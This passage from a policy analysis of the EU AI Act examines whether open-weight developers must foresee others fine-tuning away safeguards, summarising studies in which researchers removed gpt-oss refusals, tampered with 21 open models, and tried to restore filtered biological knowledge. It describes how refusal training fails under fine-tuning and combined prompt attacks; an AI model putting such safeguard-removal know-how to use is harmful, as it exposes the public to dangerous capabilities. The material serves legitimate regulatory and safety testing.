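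The case is different for a company that knowingly strips the safeguards from a systemic-risk model and sells the result, because it earns money from the change and can pay for tests. The Commission should apply the general test to such a company, even though the Commission's own questions and answers suggest that only modifications above the one-third threshold count. Williams and colleagues similarly propose regulating modifiers who knowingly alter safeguards.

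### Paragraph 65 as a division of responsibility

If the hobbyist is not a provider, only the original developer could have a duty to assess the risk. The guidelines do not directly say that the developer must account for what a hobbyist might do, but one can infer this from their reason for the one-third criterion.

When a modification exceeds the one-third criterion, the European Commission gives the modifier the systemic-risk duties because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how the risk will change (paragraph 65). Below one third, those duties do not pass to the modifier. This suggests that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, must include them in its own assessment, and answers for the resulting risk.

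The Commission has not stated this interpretation, and it does not follow from the text. Even if large modifications are unforeseeable, some small ones may be too. The Commission may have assumed that nobody has to foresee small modifications because they barely affect the risk.

That assumption is wrong for safeguards, which people can remove with very little compute. Either the original provider has to account for such changes or nobody does, and the Act supports giving the original provider that duty. Article 3(65) includes "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects in its definition of systemic risk, and Article 55 covers risks from a model's release and use as well as its development. A developer that publishes weights can easily foresee that someone will train away the refusals.

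The hobbyist's version is not the developer's model, so the developer does not have to document it. But the developer can still have a duty to find out, before publication, how easily others could make its own model dangerous. It might reply that paragraph 23 limits a model's lifecycle to development by the provider or on its behalf, and that "different considerations" apply when someone else modifies the model. However, how easily the model can be made dangerous is a property of the weights the developer is about to publish.

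The reading is much less convincing just below the threshold. With 30% of the original compute, a company could train the model in the example on 9 trillion more tokens. The original provider cannot know what the model will learn from them, and it can hardly foresee the effect of a 30% modification better than that of a 35% one. Under a sensible version of the reading, the original provider would therefore be responsible for changes it could reasonably have anticipated, with one third of the original compute as the upper limit.

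### What the Code requires before publication

The Code supports this version of the reading. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to suit the form of release and to withstand "adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking (tricking a model with carefully written prompts).

A developer that offers fine-tuning only through an API can inspect the customer's data, test the resulting model and cancel the job. If it publishes the weights, an attacker can try to remove the safeguards as often as necessary, unobserved. Refusal training that is robust enough for the API may therefore be inadequate for a downloadable model.

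Appendix 3.3 requires the developer to test how effective its safeguards are, including under fine-tuning attacks. The developer must use state-of-the-art techniques and consider whether the safeguards work as planned, how far people have circumvented or disabled them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The more the developer relies on a safeguard when judging the risk acceptable, the broader and deeper the tests must be.

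A developer that plans to publish weights can therefore justify the release in two ways. It can rely on its safeguards, but must then show that attackers could not remove them with the resources they are likely to have. Or it can assume that the safeguards will be removed and show that the risk would still be acceptable. The second approach depends on testers who can match the likely attackers, as Appendix 3.2 requires. A developer can also combine the two, for example by assuming that refusals will fail but relying on the absence of dangerous material from the training data.

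In either case, the Model Report must explain how the safeguards satisfy Measure 5.1 and what their limitations are. Reporting only how often the published version refuses requests does not meet this requirement.

These provisions make sense only if a developer can anticipate some of the changes that others will make. They do not prove that the Commission had this division of responsibility in mind, because independent experts wrote the Code and it came out eight days before the guidelines. The Code also sets a different limit from the guidelines, since a signatory must match the attackers in its risk scenarios, whatever share of the original compute they would use. If a plausible attacker could modify the model using 40% of that compute, the developer would have to consider it, although the attacker would then also be a provider under the guidelines.

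### The objection that nobody can foresee every modification

Developers can object that the possible modifications are endless. People can train a model on data that did not exist when it came out, merge it with another model, or combine fine-tuning with new tools. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt how well the effects of fine-tuning can be predicted, which supports this objection. If the original provider had to answer for every change below the one-third threshold, its responsibility would have no clear limit, and few companies would publish strong models.

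The best reply is that the developer only has to test representative worst cases, not every modification. It can choose a few capable attackers, give its own testers at least the same resources, and see how dangerous they can make the model. If the result is acceptable, the test also covers weaker attackers with the same aim, so the developer does not need to predict what data a particular hobbyist will use.

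OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) uses a similar standard, under which a developer that wants to assess an open release rigorously should test "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". The words "reasonable" and "feasibly" exclude far-fetched cases, much as proportionality does under the Code.

The reply works only if the tested cases are at least as bad as the untested ones. A test of biological knowledge does not cover cyber-attacks, and an attack on the safeguards that is strong in 2025 may be weak by 2027. The developer therefore has to choose the cases separately for each systemic risk and add a safety margin for attacks that improve after release.

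### OpenAI's worst-case test of its own model

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The model was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, in which case the Act did not require the study.

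The researchers assumed an attacker who could not train a comparable model from scratch but had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They used OpenAI's own training methods, which should be better than those available to most criminals.

This budget is close to the one-third threshold for the model. OpenAI reported 2.1 million H100 chip-hours for the original training, and a third of that is 700,000 hours, which would cost $1.4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Llama 3.1 405B took about ten times as much compute, so a modification using a third of its original compute would cost about $14 million. An attacker with a few million dollars would therefore stay well below the threshold for the larger model, and on this reading of paragraph 65, its developer would have to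 allow for that attacker.

Wallace and colleagues made one version that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general capabilities. They trained other versions both to stop refusing and to be better at biology or cyber-attacks. They compared these specialised versions with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

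| Test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Modified gpt-oss compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge needed to create biological threats | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
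| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both solved none without hints | Not compared |

The long-answer test shows why testing only the published version is not enough. That version scored zero because it refused to answer, whereas the modified one did better than the approximate expert baseline of 20%. A developer that looked only at the published version's score would have concluded that the model gave no help.

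In the cyber tests, removing refusals made no difference because the original model had never refused. Further training improved the results only slightly, within the margin of error. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor planning and stopping too early. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for an attacker who searches public code for flaws offline, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

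OpenAI rates a model's biology capability as "High" if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified model had not reached this level, or the corresponding one for cyber-attacks. Wallace and colleagues also found that, on most biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss before modification. They had not fine-tuned the other open models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become.

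The study is good evidence that a developer can examine cheap modifications before release. OpenAI's team went further than a hobbyist who only trains away refusals, so the test covers the hobbyist's change for biological and cyber risks. It does not cover manipulation or loss of control, the other two risks that every signatory must assess.

The evidence is also limited within the domains it covers. The training data was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The scaffolds were simple, and the researchers did not restore the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A patient attacker might do better on all these points. A reassuring result for a 2025 model depends on that model's limited abilities, so another developer cannot rely on it for a stronger model. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open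 models may reach the High level if progress continues.

They share the critics' worry about a series of small increases in risk, and advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds to what people can already download. This matters for how paragraph 65 is read, because a developer who considered only the added risk could correctly foresee a cheap modification and still dismiss it each time because someone else's model was nearly as bad.

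### How well safeguards survive fine-tuning

OpenAI's team assumed that refusals would fail and measured what the model could do without them. Hossain and colleagues tested whether that assumption holds for other models. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models and tried 40 settings for each combination, because poorly chosen settings can make a model look robust.

They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This condition excluded attacks that produced models that complied with every request but were too impaired to be of much use to a criminal.

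At least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models, and every worst-case score was above 0.74. These included five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist such attacks. The main comparison covers models with up to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systemic-risk models have, and the score measures how readily a model helps more than its real ability to cause harm. Still, a developer would need strong evidence of its own to claim that its model will keep refusing harmful requests after publication.

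The study also shows that training compute is a poor measure of this kind of change. Some of the attacks alter the model's internal calculations without any training, so they would count as using no training compute under the Commission's rules.

Developers may do better by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and for some models they first removed documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents, and filtering took less than 1% of the training compute. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects.

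The researchers then tried to train the missing knowledge into the filtered models. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid another safeguard the team tested. Filtering could therefore also protect against accidental tampering.

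Even this attack was far below the Commission's threshold of one third. It used 305 million tokens, or 0.055% of the original 550 billion, so an attacker could use about 600 times as much data before reaching the threshold. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms and that longer training would cost an attacker little. They expect obtaining good data to be harder. The public set of proxy data and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and actually dangerous data might be harder to assemble.

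The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it might if the model had a search tool. A different safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and text supplied in the prompt. A developer that relies on filtering therefore needs to test these attacks together, because a model that withstands each one separately may still fail against both.

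Filtering training data also works better for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model than for making it refuse harmful requests. A model can produce abuse or try to comply with a harmful request without precise facts, and earlier experiments with filtering toxic text had mixed results. Filtering would probably help more against biological weapons than against manipulation.

OpenAI had less success with filtering. It halved the amount of some biology-related data for gpt-oss and found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. The two results are compatible, because halving some data sets leaves a great deal to learn from, and OpenAI's model was far more capable. A developer therefore cannot assume its filter has worked, and has to compare the filtered model with a similar unfiltered one, or at least try to restore the missing knowledge.

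O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that when an attack fails in their tests, this does not prove that every attack will fail. The same is true of all such tests, so the results give only a lower bound on how dangerous the model can become. A developer can use them to show that known attacks at a given cost do not work, but must allow for better attacks in its safety margin.

### When the modified version appears

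Suppose the developer assumed in its Model Report that refusals would fail, and the hobbyist's version then becomes popular. The developer may not have to change its judgement, because it has already accepted that risk. The developer should still run the same dangerous-capability tests on the hobbyist's version. If the scores are higher than in its own worst-case test, its assessment was incomplete and it has to update the report.

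A developer that relied on refusals to argue that the risk was acceptable is in a worse position, because the hobbyist has removed the basis for that argument. The developer must reassess the risk and, if necessary, withdraw the model, although withdrawal will not affect copies already downloaded. Developers therefore have a strong practical reason to assume before publication that refusals will fail.

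### If the developer never signed the Code

Measure 5.1 and Appendix 3.3 do not bind Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, because none of them has signed the Code. Article 55 still applies to any of them that publishes a systemic-risk model. It requires adversarial testing and the mitigation of systemic risks, but does not mention fine-tuning attacks. A non-signatory could therefore argue that it only has to test the published version with adversarial prompts.

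That argument is weak for an open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open models were already public in 2025, so a developer cannot plausibly call the removal of refusals unforeseeable. The European Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their measures with the Code's, and a developer that did so would also have to explain why it had left out hostile fine-tuning. It could use a different method from OpenAI's, as long as it addressed the same risk.

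The AI Office can use its ordinary powers to check:

- Under Article 91, it could ask which attackers and budgets the developer considered, how the model performed without refusals, and what safety margin the developer applied.
- Under Article 92, it could have experts fine-tune the model themselves. They can download the weights, but may need the developer's help to learn what it filtered from the training data or to obtain unpublished test versions.
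- Under Article 93, it could request better safeguards for future versions, or restrictions on the model's distribution.

The developer could be fined only for its own failure to assess or mitigate the risk, because the Act does not make it the provider of the hobbyist's version. It would have a good defence if it had tested reasonable worst cases and the hobbyist used an unexpected technique, but not if it had never tried to remove its own safeguards.

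Two limits on these powers matter in practice. The Commission cannot yet fine Meta for failing to test Llama 3.1 405B, because the grace period for older models runs until August 2027. And if the original model is not a systemic-risk model, its developer has no duty under Article 55 to test what happens when someone removes the safeguards. The Commission might be able to designate it as one, but the duties would then begin only after the weights were public.

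The AI Office could do little about the hobbyist, because its powers under Chapter V are aimed at providers and the hobbyist is not one. It could ask Hugging Face to remove the modified version, but a website that only hosts a model is not its provider either, so removal would depend on the site's cooperation or on other laws. The hobbyist may face civil or criminal liability if someone uses the model to cause harm, but the guidelines do not address this because they concern only the AI Act.
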